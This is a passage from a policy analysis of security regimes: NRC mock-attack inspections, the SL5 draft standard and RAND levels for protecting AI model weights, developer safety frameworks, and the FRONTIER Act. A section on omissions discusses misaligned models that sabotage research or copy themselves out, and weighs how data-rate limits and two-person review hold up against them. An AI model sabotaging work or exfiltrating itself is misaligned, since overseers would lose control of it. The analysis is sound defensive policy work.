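The latest changes follow a May 2025 executive order directing the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactors. In February, the NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed letting plants write the detailed attack scenario, subject to the agency's approval. It also proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective" and the automatic finding against a plant that loses. The staff argued that the labels had created a win-or-lose mentality and led to disputes about how to plan the attacks. The commissioners approved both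 proposals in April, in *Staff Requirements* (2026).

However, they rejected the staff's request for two NRC-led exercises per visit. The staff had warned that a single exercise might end quickly or test only one kind of attack. If a poorly defended plant would lose half of its exercises, it would pass a single one 50% of the time but two in a row only 25% of the time.

Edwin Lyman, a long-standing critic of the NRC, argued in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that letting plants run their own tests creates a conflict of interest that Congress had told the agency to avoid. He compared the future exercises to professional wrestling. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, replied for the agency in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that the NRC will still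 choose the target, and that plants can make the scenarios more realistic because they know their own buildings best.

Groom's answer is fairly convincing for the exercises the NRC still leads, but much less so for the plant-run exercises after 2028. The NRC's staff say three things protect the current exercises from conflicts of interest: an independent attacking force, standard laser equipment from the government, and scenarios that the NRC develops. Exercises run by plants have none of these. The attacking force is only partly independent even today, since an industry association manages one team and two plant operators manage the other, though NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee them. The staff have until June 2028 to present a plan for the change, so they could still add replacements for these protections.

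Dropping the grade may matter less than it seems, because plants that lost a mock attack never received more than a green finding. The end of the published count may matter more. The staff noted that the yearly report to Congress would need a new format, since the agency would no longer formally decide who had won. Outsiders would then lose one of the few ways to follow the programme's results over time.

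### The two designs side by side

Anyone designing a hybrid regime, including those now proposed for AI developers, faces most of the choices in this table. The nuclear column describes the exercises that the NRC still leads.

| Choice | European finance | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the test | Selected firms, mostly large | Every operating plant |
| Attackers to imitate | At least three scenarios for that firm | One defined threat for all reactors |
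| Who writes the attack | Hired testers, with the authority's approval | The NRC, or the plant with the NRC's approval |
| Do the defenders know? | No | Yes |
| After a poor result | Repair plan for the supervisor | Plant corrects the weakness, and inspectors check a sample of corrections |
| What the public learns | The technical standard requires no publication | Yearly totals until now, without plant names |

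The European design is better at testing whether defenders notice an intruder, and failure to notice was the main problem in the SILENTSHIELD exercise. It also gives regulators a repair plan for every finding. The nuclear design covers every plant and, because all reactors face the same defined threat, it comes closer to a common standard. Neither design lets the public compare organisations.

In both regimes, the baseline covers far more than the exercise can. NRC inspectors made 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, including 41 from cybersecurity inspections and five from force-on-force inspections. Nearly all were of very low significance, so the count does not show which method found the more dangerous problems. But a mock assault cannot reveal whether a guard passed a background check, whether the plant can account for its nuclear material, or whether someone could tamper with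 its computers.

Some physical weaknesses are also easier to inspect than to attack. NRC staff plan to stop staging mock assaults through "unattended openings", narrow passages that cross a security boundary, because such attacks are difficult to simulate fairly. Other inspections would check the openings instead.

The number of findings across power plants and fuel facilities fell by 48% from 2024 to 2025, while the number of inspections fell by only 10%. Plants may have improved, but the NRC also told its inspectors in June 2025 to examine only the minimum number of samples unless a plant was performing badly, and inspectors usually find fewer problems when they examine fewer samples.

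### Fewer fixed rules and fewer independent tests

The NRC is now cutting its baseline inspections as well. The staff estimated that the changes approved in April would reduce them from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. Cybersecurity inspections will happen every three years instead of every two, although they produce the most findings. The staff expected many findings in the first years of a new requirement and believe that plants now comply better, but acknowledge that problems could go unnoticed for longer. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the overall change much as critics of checklists might, arguing that inspectors should assess a plant's security as a whole instead of reviewing a list of separate requirements.

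A further proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, would replace many fixed requirements with broader standards of performance. It would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and the prescribed lighting level, and cut the required tactical drills from four a year to two. Individual guards would have to take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of every year, though each plant would still hold at least one annually. The agency estimates savings of between $45 million and $52 million a year. Even if all of that went to the 95 reactors counted in Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, each would save roughly $500,000 a year.

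The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC had completed under the executive order.

The lighting rule shows why the agency wants more flexibility. Requiring a fixed brightness made sense when guards relied on their eyes, but modern sensors can work better in the dark. NRC chair Ho Nieh argued in the agency's 23 June announcement that the current rules reflect past threats and technologies (NRC, 2026). Plants that comply today would not have to change anything, and all plants would still have to detect, assess, intercept and defeat attackers.

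Lyman's harshest criticism is of the proposal to change what plant defences must achieve. Plants now have to prevent significant damage to the reactor core, but the proposal would instead require them to keep any release of radiation below set dose limits. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman called it "the height of irresponsibility" to accept attacks that cause disasters worse than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Lyman also objects to letting plants rely entirely on local police or other outside forces for armed defence, because police have other duties, might arrive late and lack the training to fight a terrorist group. Plants would need the NRC's approval before using this option.

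Performance-based rules need results that the regulator can measure, as Coglianese and Lazer argued, and the force-on-force exercise is the closest thing the NRC has to a measurement. The agency is proposing to rely more on performance while it stops running the exercise. It says it would review new plants' security plans and use inspections to check changes at existing plants, but it is cutting inspections too.

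The minimum of ten responders is crude and may be too high for some reactor designs, but an inspector can check it on any night of the year by counting the guards. To find out whether seven would be enough, the NRC would need a realistic mock attack, which the plant itself would stage after 2028.

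## Security standards for AI developers: the SL5 draft

The NRC defines the attackers that nuclear plants must be able to stop, but AI developers have no official equivalent. RAND, a US research organisation, has come closest by describing five security levels for protecting model weights, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. A group of security specialists has since drafted a baseline for the highest level.

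Cyber Essentials is useful largely because it is cheap and reaches thousands of firms that would never hire a tester. Those advantages matter much less for the SL5 draft, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and all of them can afford a good red team. The case for the draft therefore has to rest on something other than coverage and cost.

### RAND's five levels

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND (2024) estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words. Anyone who copied the weights could use the model cheaply, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They then worked out what it would take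 to stop five classes of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the checks and tests at that level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | Outside reviews and rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Continual penetration tests, and an elite outside red team that can see designs and code |
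| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Repeated attempts to steal the weights, and FedRAMP's high baseline |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL3 also includes NIST SP 800-171, the source of the Pentagon's 110 requirements for its suppliers. So from SL2 upwards, RAND combines required controls with attempts to break in. RAND offered the levels as guidance for security teams and described them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime."

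### An overlay for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, set out to turn the top level into a standard. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre companies. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) came out in March as version 0.1. The current text, updated on 4 June, has 43 controls from 10 of NIST's control families. According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from MATS, a research training programme, the team is working on another version, but it doesn't appear to be public yet.

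The SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue, and gives three reasons for that choice. The catalogue has a long record and is the usual choice of high-security organisations. Organisations that already use it can adopt the new requirements more easily. An overlay also shows only the new requirements, so readers do not have to find them among hundreds of familiar ones.

The third advantage has a drawback, because the 43 controls are far from a complete baseline. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, and the SL5 Task Force states that a developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The 43 do not include SI-2, the patching control, so a company could meet all of them and still have an unpatched server like the one in the SILENTSHIELD exercise.

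### Three controls an inspector could check

Some of the 43 controls require a lot of judgment, but for at least three, an inspector with no hacking skills could establish most of the facts.

The draft bans any connection between the outside world and the network on which a company develops and runs its most sensitive models. The network may link several sites, but the traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one product has a hidden flaw. An inspector can trace every cable that leaves the building and look for wireless equipment, which the draft also bans. The ban would not rule out every attack, since RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes ways to reach isolated networks. The network also needs data from outside, which arrives in a separate staging area where software screens it for malicious content. The draft concedes that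 no current screening is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Within that network, the weights stay in an even more isolated group of machines called a weight enclave. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave each second. This limit relies on the weights being very large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also identifies their size as a natural defence, because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers and moving them unnoticed is hard. The draft leaves each company to set its own limit. The table shows what three possible limits would mean for weights of two terabytes, counting six bytes to a word.

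| Limit per second | Time to copy the weights | Words of ordinary output per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | 23 days | 170,000 |
| 100 kilobytes | 231 days | 17,000 |
| 10 kilobytes | 6.3 years | 1,700 |

At the lowest limit, the model would probably be obsolete before a thief finished stealing the weights. Even a thief who could compress them to a quarter of their size would need 19 months, and would have to use the whole allowance without anyone noticing that legitimate work had stopped. An inspector could check the limit by timing a large test file sent out of the enclave. NIST's underlying control also requires regular attempts to smuggle data out, so this part of the baseline includes a test. But 1,700 words a second is very little for a company with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while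 others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

The last of the three is a two-person rule. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the rooms that house the network. Commands that affect the weights or their encryption keys also need approval from two people, at least one of whom must have the highest clearance. An inspector could compare the door records with the staff list, then ask one employee to try to export a file alone. The rule fails if both people are working for the attacker. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion less likely, and the draft would require the most trusted staff to be rescreened every 13 months. However, the draft acknowledges that a private company cannot vet people as thoroughly as a government can.

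### Requirements that must come before the building

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which means deciding some things now. The secure rooms need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, with shielding to contain the faint radio signals that computers give off. Adding these to a finished data centre would be slow and expensive.

Chips take even more planning. Several controls depend on features inside AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. For example, an accelerator must prevent the computer it is plugged into from reading its memory, and must only run software that has a valid digital signature. Manufacturers have to include these features before they send the final design to the factory.

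A red team would arrive too late to help with either. The federal agency in the SILENTSHIELD exercise could change its passwords once it learned they were weak, but a developer that learned in 2029 that its chips lacked memory protection might have to wait for a new generation of chips. The risk of such a delay is a good argument for a baseline, and the earlier cases depended on it less.

Long lead times are a reason to write requirements early, but they don't justify leaving out the tests. Testers can attack designs, sample chips and prototypes. The draft already tells developers to check a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, and MATS's *Guy*, a staff profile, reports that the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. Long lead times also make errors in the baseline expensive, because a company may have built a useless requirement into several buildings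 before anyone finds out. Attacking a mock-up now could save a great deal of money.

### Ten testers against a thousand attackers

The other argument concerns the attacker that SL5 assumes: an operation of about 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Suppose a developer hires ten excellent testers for three months, and take "years" to mean only two. The attacker then has this many times more labour:

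(1,000 people × 2 years) ÷ (10 people × 0.25 years) = 2,000 ÷ 2.5 = 800

The developer would need 8,000 testers to do the same amount of work within three months. The gap in money is wider. If each of the ten testers works 60 days at an illustrative $1,000 a day, the test costs $600,000, and the attacker's budget is almost 1,700 times that.

These ratios probably understate the difference. The assumed attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public and can use a state's existing infrastructure. They can also do things that no contract could authorise, such as threatening an employee's family or tampering with equipment at a supplier's factory.

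Suppose the billion-dollar operation would certainly defeat a data centre, but the ten testers would get into such a place only 5% of the time and never into a secure one. By Kaur's formula, a clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the data centre was insecure should still put it at about 49% after the developer has spent $600,000 on the test.

AI agents could narrow the gap in labour, since a developer can run thousands of them and has early access to its own best models. But attackers can use agents too, and agents are little help in testing whether an employee would take a bribe.

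A better reply is to make the testers' job easier. European banks' testers get a login when they are stuck. A developer could likewise assume that the attacker has already got past the outer defences, give ten testers a trusted employee's account and a place inside the network, and see whether they can move the weights out. RAND's levels include tests of this kind. These tests don't measure how hard it is to get that far, but they can show whether a particular layer works, and ten people may be enough for that.

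If no affordable test can imitate the attacker, no test can confirm that the baseline's 43 controls would stop one either. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much protection is possible. At the extremes, some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Controls differ in how much they depend on the attacker's skill. Staff screening works only if the screeners are more skilled than the attacker's recruiters. The data limit depends much less on skill, because sending two terabytes at ten kilobytes a second takes 6.3 years. To get the weights out faster, an attacker would have to defeat the hardware or carry them out physically. The argument from the size of the attacker therefore supports controls that impose physical limits much better than it supports the rest of the draft.

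### Objections to the draft

Nobody has publicly shown a working data centre that meets the draft, and in 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at that time. Mock data centres may show that engineers can build a compliant facility, but not that researchers could work productively in it.

Some specialists doubt the whole approach of adding controls to general-purpose computers. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, conclude that it "has limited upside." They describe a data centre built for a single purpose, with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* maintains that proven technology is already good enough to build such data centres for running finished models. That may suit an intelligence agency that needs answers from one model, but it would suit a developer much less well, because a developer's researchers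 change their software constantly. A special-purpose design also needs a specification before construction starts, so the objection is to the particular overlay more than to having a baseline.

The draft also protects some secrets much better than others. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass on some valuable research ideas in a short conversation. A limit on outgoing data would not stop that.

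A more serious omission concerns misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat model* treats a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves measures designed for that danger to later versions, explaining that defences against states would cover much of the same ground. This is partly right, because the data limit applies whether a spy or a model is sending the data. The two-person rule is less reassuring, because if a model writes some of the code that protects the enclave, two honest reviewers could both approve a flaw that neither understands. The draft also lets models write and run experiments outside the enclave without full human review of the code. It confines these experiments to restricted environments, so safety depends on how well those environments hold, which testers could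 usefully check now by attacking them.

The task force lists questions it has not answered. It does not know how low the data limit should be, or whether the enclave needs its own building, room or only rack. It also has not settled how to train one model across several sites, since the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and would have staff move large files on encrypted drives. Close monitoring of employees may conflict with privacy laws in California and Illinois.

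Inspectors can check compliance with a limit once it is set, but setting it takes research and experiments. The draft lets a company's own security chief or site manager certify that its secure rooms meet the standard, and the task force also asks whether this gives real assurance compared with government approval. The Pentagon's experience with contractors who scored themselves suggests that self-certification often would not.

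### What developers promise now

The draft is not binding, so developers' own safety frameworks remain the main public record of what they have promised. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, summarises and grades these frameworks as they stood in early June.

| Developer | Framework | Outside audit it describes | Grade for safety framework |
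|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | A roughly yearly review of whether the company followed its main procedures | B− |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Regular audits of security controls for models above a capability threshold | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | None | C |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | None | C− |
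| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | None | D |

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no framework of their own, although all four had signed more general commitments.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to a hybrid regime. Outside auditors check its security controls against relevant standards and known threats. When OpenAI thinks it warranted, independent testers also try to defeat a model's safeguards against misuse, as they did before the release of GPT-5. Anthropic combines a yearly procedural review with testing by its own red team. It also promises an outside review of its risk report on a highly capable model if it has removed significant information from the public version. The yearly review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes," so Anthropic could pass by faithfully following a weak procedure.

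Compliance audits and adversarial tests do not always examine the same thing. OpenAI's auditors look at how well the company protects its systems, while the testers look at what users can get a model to do. A model that refuses every harmful request may still be stored on a server that a thief can reach. The audits and tests in RAND's levels are better matched, because the testers try to steal the same weights that the controls are meant to protect.

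Companies can also rewrite their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous thresholds. Those pledges were not about protecting weights, but security commitments in the same documents are no harder to change. A legal duty to protect weights would be harder for companies to change.

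### Whether the index can compare them

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts each graded some or all of the six subject areas, and the institute averaged their letter grades. The experts saw the same evidence about every company but decided for themselves how to weight each indicator.

This is a reasonable way to compare what companies have published, but it cannot show whose weights are safest. The institute acknowledges that it does not assess spending on protecting weights, because companies rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume their official statements are true.

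Anthropic's B− and OpenAI's C+ are therefore no evidence that Anthropic's weights are harder to steal. A company gets no credit for excellent audits that its framework doesn't mention, but it might get credit for audits it describes and never carries out. MORSECORP's reported score of 104 had the same weakness until someone checked it, though the Pentagon at least had 110 specific requirements to check it against.

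A common baseline for AI developers would make a similar check possible, but several are now in preparation. In July, a NIST (2026) workshop included talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published that month, covers only the computing systems and leaves buildings, staff and suppliers, the SL5 draft's main subjects, to a related project. These efforts could fit together well, but if each developer picks a different standard, their results will be no easier to compare than their frameworks are now.

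IAPS recommends starting with current best practice and moving up in stages. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adapting a proven baseline until a standard for AI data centres exists. Both approaches make sense for comparing companies, because RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels and a company's distance from SL5 may not mean much when nobody has reached it.

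Developers could start even sooner. SL3 already includes SP 800-171, so an outside assessor could score each company's weight storage and training systems on the Pentagon's existing scale, from −203 to 110. The score would omit most of what makes SL3 harder than ordinary good practice, such as the defences against insiders, but it would be the first independently checked figure on developers' security that was comparable across companies. Publishing only the totals, as the NRC does for its mock attacks, would avoid showing thieves which requirements a company had failed.

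## The FRONTIER Act and other hybrid proposals for AI developers

No American law requires AI developers to obtain or publish a security score of that kind. The most developed proposal for outside checks on developers is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would make large developers publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. The largest developers would also need a licensed outsider to judge whether they had reduced the risk enough.

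Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending, after referral to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it turns one part of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislative text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft also covered matters such as workforce development and AI literacy. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill may also compete with a second proposal, announced in November in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

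### Two layers of checking

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly compliance audit |
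| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Undergo assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

A company has to pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on training and sold nothing would therefore have to file only the reports in the first row.

The framework and the assessments concern catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. For example, the model might help someone build a weapon, or it might itself carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

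The framework must describe how the developer handles nine subjects, including how it sets risk thresholds, decides whether to release a model, and protects unpublished model weights from theft and tampering. A description is not yet a compliance baseline, because a developer could write only that it "limits access to authorised staff". The minimum would come from regulations, which a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would have 180 days to write and would have to review every year. The regulations could be as loose as the list in the bill, or they could borrow specific controls from NIST's catalogue or RAND's security levels. The quality of the first layer would depend almost entirely on that choice.

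Each year an outside auditor would check whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced.

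In the second layer, the verifier judges performance by deciding whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) calls this the benchmark for the verifier's assessment.

This benchmark is hard to apply. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible accident would cost $10 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of that accident at 1 in 1,000 expects a loss of $10 billion and passes the model, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 expects a loss of $100 billion and fails it. Test prompts can't measure that chance directly, however many are run, because it also depends on who uses the model and what else goes wrong. Honest verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer could look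 for a more lenient one.

The bill deters lenient verifiers mainly by threatening their licences. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a business reason to report problems, which the Pentagon's contractor assessors mostly lack. The threat works only if somebody discovers the mistake, though, and catastrophes are rare enough that a careless verifier could stay in business for years.

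The sponsors also seem to have avoided the problem that stopped the Pentagon's audits, which was a deadline with too few assessors to meet it. Companies would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. Only a handful of companies would need a verifier, and GAO would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they remained independent of the industry. But an under secretary could keep the second layer from ever starting by licensing nobody.

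### No duty to run adversarial tests

The FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to attack a model or a network. The term "red-teaming" appears only in section 9, which covers state laws. Developers must assess whether their models have dangerous capabilities, but they could do this with automated question sets. Organisations that apply for a verifier's licence must explain which benchmarks and methods they would use. One applicant might propose repeated attempts to steal the model's weights, and another might propose reading documents and interviewing staff.

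The bill is still a hybrid, because it combines required measures with a judgment of actual performance, but it leaves the method of judging to others. DORA, the European law for banks, is much more specific, since its technical standard sets a minimum length for the simulated attack.

There are decent reasons for the bill not to require red-teaming. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for not freezing one testing method into statute. A bare duty to "conduct red-teaming" would also achieve little, since a developer could meet it by having two inexperienced testers work for a weekend. An effective duty would need rules on the testers' instructions, effort and access, which suit regulations better than a statute. The under secretary already has to set minimum requirements for assessments and could include adversarial tests.

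States would have less freedom to fill the gap. Section 9 would stop them from imposing new duties on developers to disclose red-team results or submit to outside assessment of catastrophic risk. Oddly, as written, it seems to let a state order developers to run their own tests, as long as the state does not ask to see the results or require an outsider to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* calls the override of state safeguards controversial and says it had already drawn opposition when the sponsors released their earlier draft.

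### The power to order a second assessment

Section 5(h) of the bill addresses the complaint that nobody can repeat a test. It lets the under secretary, at any time, require a very large developer to obtain a further assessment or a licensed verifier to submit one. The stated purposes are to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", to evaluate whether the developer has made recommended repairs, and to monitor significant changes in risk.

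The bill does not define "reproduce" or "validate", and they could mean quite different things. To reproduce a finding, a verifier might run the same attacks on the same version of the model and check whether the success rate is about the same. To validate it, a second verifier might use its own methods and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Reproduction would catch a lucky run or a false report. Validation could also catch a blind spot in the first verifier's methods, which makes it more valuable, but a disagreement would be harder to interpret.

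The text refers to "a licensed IVO" (an independent verification organisation), so the under secretary could apparently choose a different verifier from the one the developer hired, but is not required to. A verifier has a reason to confirm its own earlier findings, so the regulations could usefully bar verifiers from checking their own work.

Repeating an assessment also requires good records. Each assessment report must describe its scope and methods, and the developer and verifier must keep the supporting materials for five years. It is unclear whether those materials include an exact copy of the tested model. Without one, a second verifier would have to test whatever model the developer was running by then, and could not tell an error in the first report from a change in the model.

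The power to order a check on repairs may be the more useful one. Pillitiere's defence unit could not get its red team back to confirm its fixes, and the technical standard for European banks does not require testers to return. Under this proposal, an official could require such a check.

### What a developer could be fined for

On a first reading, developers face fines for breaching duties that an inspector can check, while an unfavorable risk assessment leads only to advice unless there is an emergency. The text mostly supports this reading.

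| What the developer does | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Publishes no framework, or skips the yearly audit | Fine of up to $1 million a day |
| Breaks a commitment in its own framework | Fine of up to $1 million a day |
| Hires no verifier, refuses it access or ignores an order for a second assessment | Fine of up to $1 million a day |
| Materially misrepresents the facts in its response to an assessment | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
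| Gets a verdict that its risk is too high | Recommended corrections and a published summary |
| Declines to make the corrections | The verifier's written opinion on whether its response is adequate, which goes to the under secretary |
| Creates an imminent catastrophic risk | Order suspending or restricting the model, and up to $10 million a day for disobeying |

Suppose a verifier finds that researchers at a very large developer routinely copy model weights onto their laptops. The developer has 14 days to respond and replies that it will fix the problem next year. The verifier then has seven days to state whether that is good enough, and concludes that it is not. By the thirtieth day the under secretary has both documents and the public has a summary, but nothing in section 5 makes the developer act sooner.

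The result changes if the developer's framework states that weights never leave company servers. Copying them to laptops would break that commitment, and the attorney general could seek up to $60 million if the violation lasted 60 days. A framework that promised only "appropriate safeguards" would be much harder to enforce. As in the Health Net case, this gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less. Developers would have to publicly justify major changes to a framework within 30 days. That requirement should discourage some weakening, but it would not stop a company from writing a vague framework from the start.

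One clause tells the under secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". It appears among the rules for verifiers and probably applies only to them, but a bold under secretary might use it to compel developers too. The fines for bad frameworks apply to violations of section 4, while the power to set minimum requirements is in section 3. A court would probably read the two together, but Congress could easily remove the doubt. Section 5 also seems to contain a drafting error, because its list of finable duties includes a subsection that requires nothing of developers and omits the next one, which requires them to keep records.

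The gap between advice and emergency orders is more serious. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on a discussion forum, notes that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. Although Fathom supports the bill, it also wants the government to have more ways to push companies to close gaps early.

The emergency power is strong. The commerce secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without warning if the danger leaves no time to give it. The order lasts up to 45 days, and courts generally cannot block it in that time. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. Wilfully breaking an order can bring up to ten years in prison. But the secretary must find that the catastrophic risk is present or impending, and poorly protected weights might not qualify until a theft was under way.

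The bill also lacks a channel for the kind of whistleblower who exposed MORSECORP's false score. Members of the public, and so presumably employees, could report serious incidents in confidence, but Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation of the regime itself. This seems a serious omission, since staff see a company all year and an auditor sees it for only a few weeks.

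### Laws that already exist

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and was the model for much of the FRONTIER Act's first layer. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to SB 53, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027.

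Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes a chapter on safety and security. In the United States, section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, as an extension of existing schemes such as CMMC.

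| Law | Baseline | Testing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A published framework, including how the developer secures unreleased weights | Developers disclose their risk assessments and any use of outside evaluators, but need not hire any | State attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days | Much the same | State attorney general, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
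| EU AI Act and code of practice | A list of security measures, or alternatives that achieve the same aims | The Act requires adversarial testing of models, and the code adds security red-teaming | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Section 1513 (US defence) | A framework for the Pentagon to write | Left to the framework | Contract terms |

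SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to keep their own promises, but neither requires an audit to check whether they do. An attorney general would usually have to learn of a breach from an incident, a journalist or an employee. California at least protects employees who report dangers. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would be a real addition because no law now requires anyone outside the developer to check these promises.

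The European regime comes closest to a full hybrid. Its code lists measures that an inspector could verify, such as multifactor authentication, encryption of stored weights and a register of every copy's location. It also calls for regular red-team exercises and outside security reviews, where appropriate to the risk. Developers must at least aim to stop insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, a goal roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3. A company that has not signed the code is still subject to the Act but must show compliance in another way.

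The EU AI Act requires developers to conduct and document adversarial tests, but does not specify who must do the testing or how many attacks they must attempt, so two companies' clean results would not be comparable. The European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so there is little evidence of how strictly it will interpret "adequate" security.

Section 1513 could become the most detailed baseline of the four, because the Pentagon already has 110 requirements and a scoring scale to build on. Developers that misreported their controls would also risk liability under the False Claims Act. But the section covers only developers that sell to the Pentagon, and the contractor programme it would extend is under review.

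### Assurance levels, a leaked draft and evaluators in the building

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose grading audits rather than companies, with four assurance levels based on how much confidence an outsider can place in an audit's conclusions. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time with limited access to private information. Level 2 requires more access, less reliance on the company's own statements and a broader look at the organisation. At level 4, the highest, monitoring is continuous and robust enough to withstand a company's attempts to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

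RAND's levels grade a company's defences, so a level 2 audit could find good evidence that those defences would stop only amateurs. Reporting both the RAND level and the audit level would help buyers and regulators, since a claim to have reached SL3 means little if only the company's word supports it. The FRONTIER Act gives its verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and requires ongoing assessment, which seems well above audit level 1. But access does not determine how the verifier uses it, and a level 2 audit might still include no attempt to break in.

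Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Its policy director, Nat Purser, praised the bill's auditing provisions and its narrower limits on state law, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

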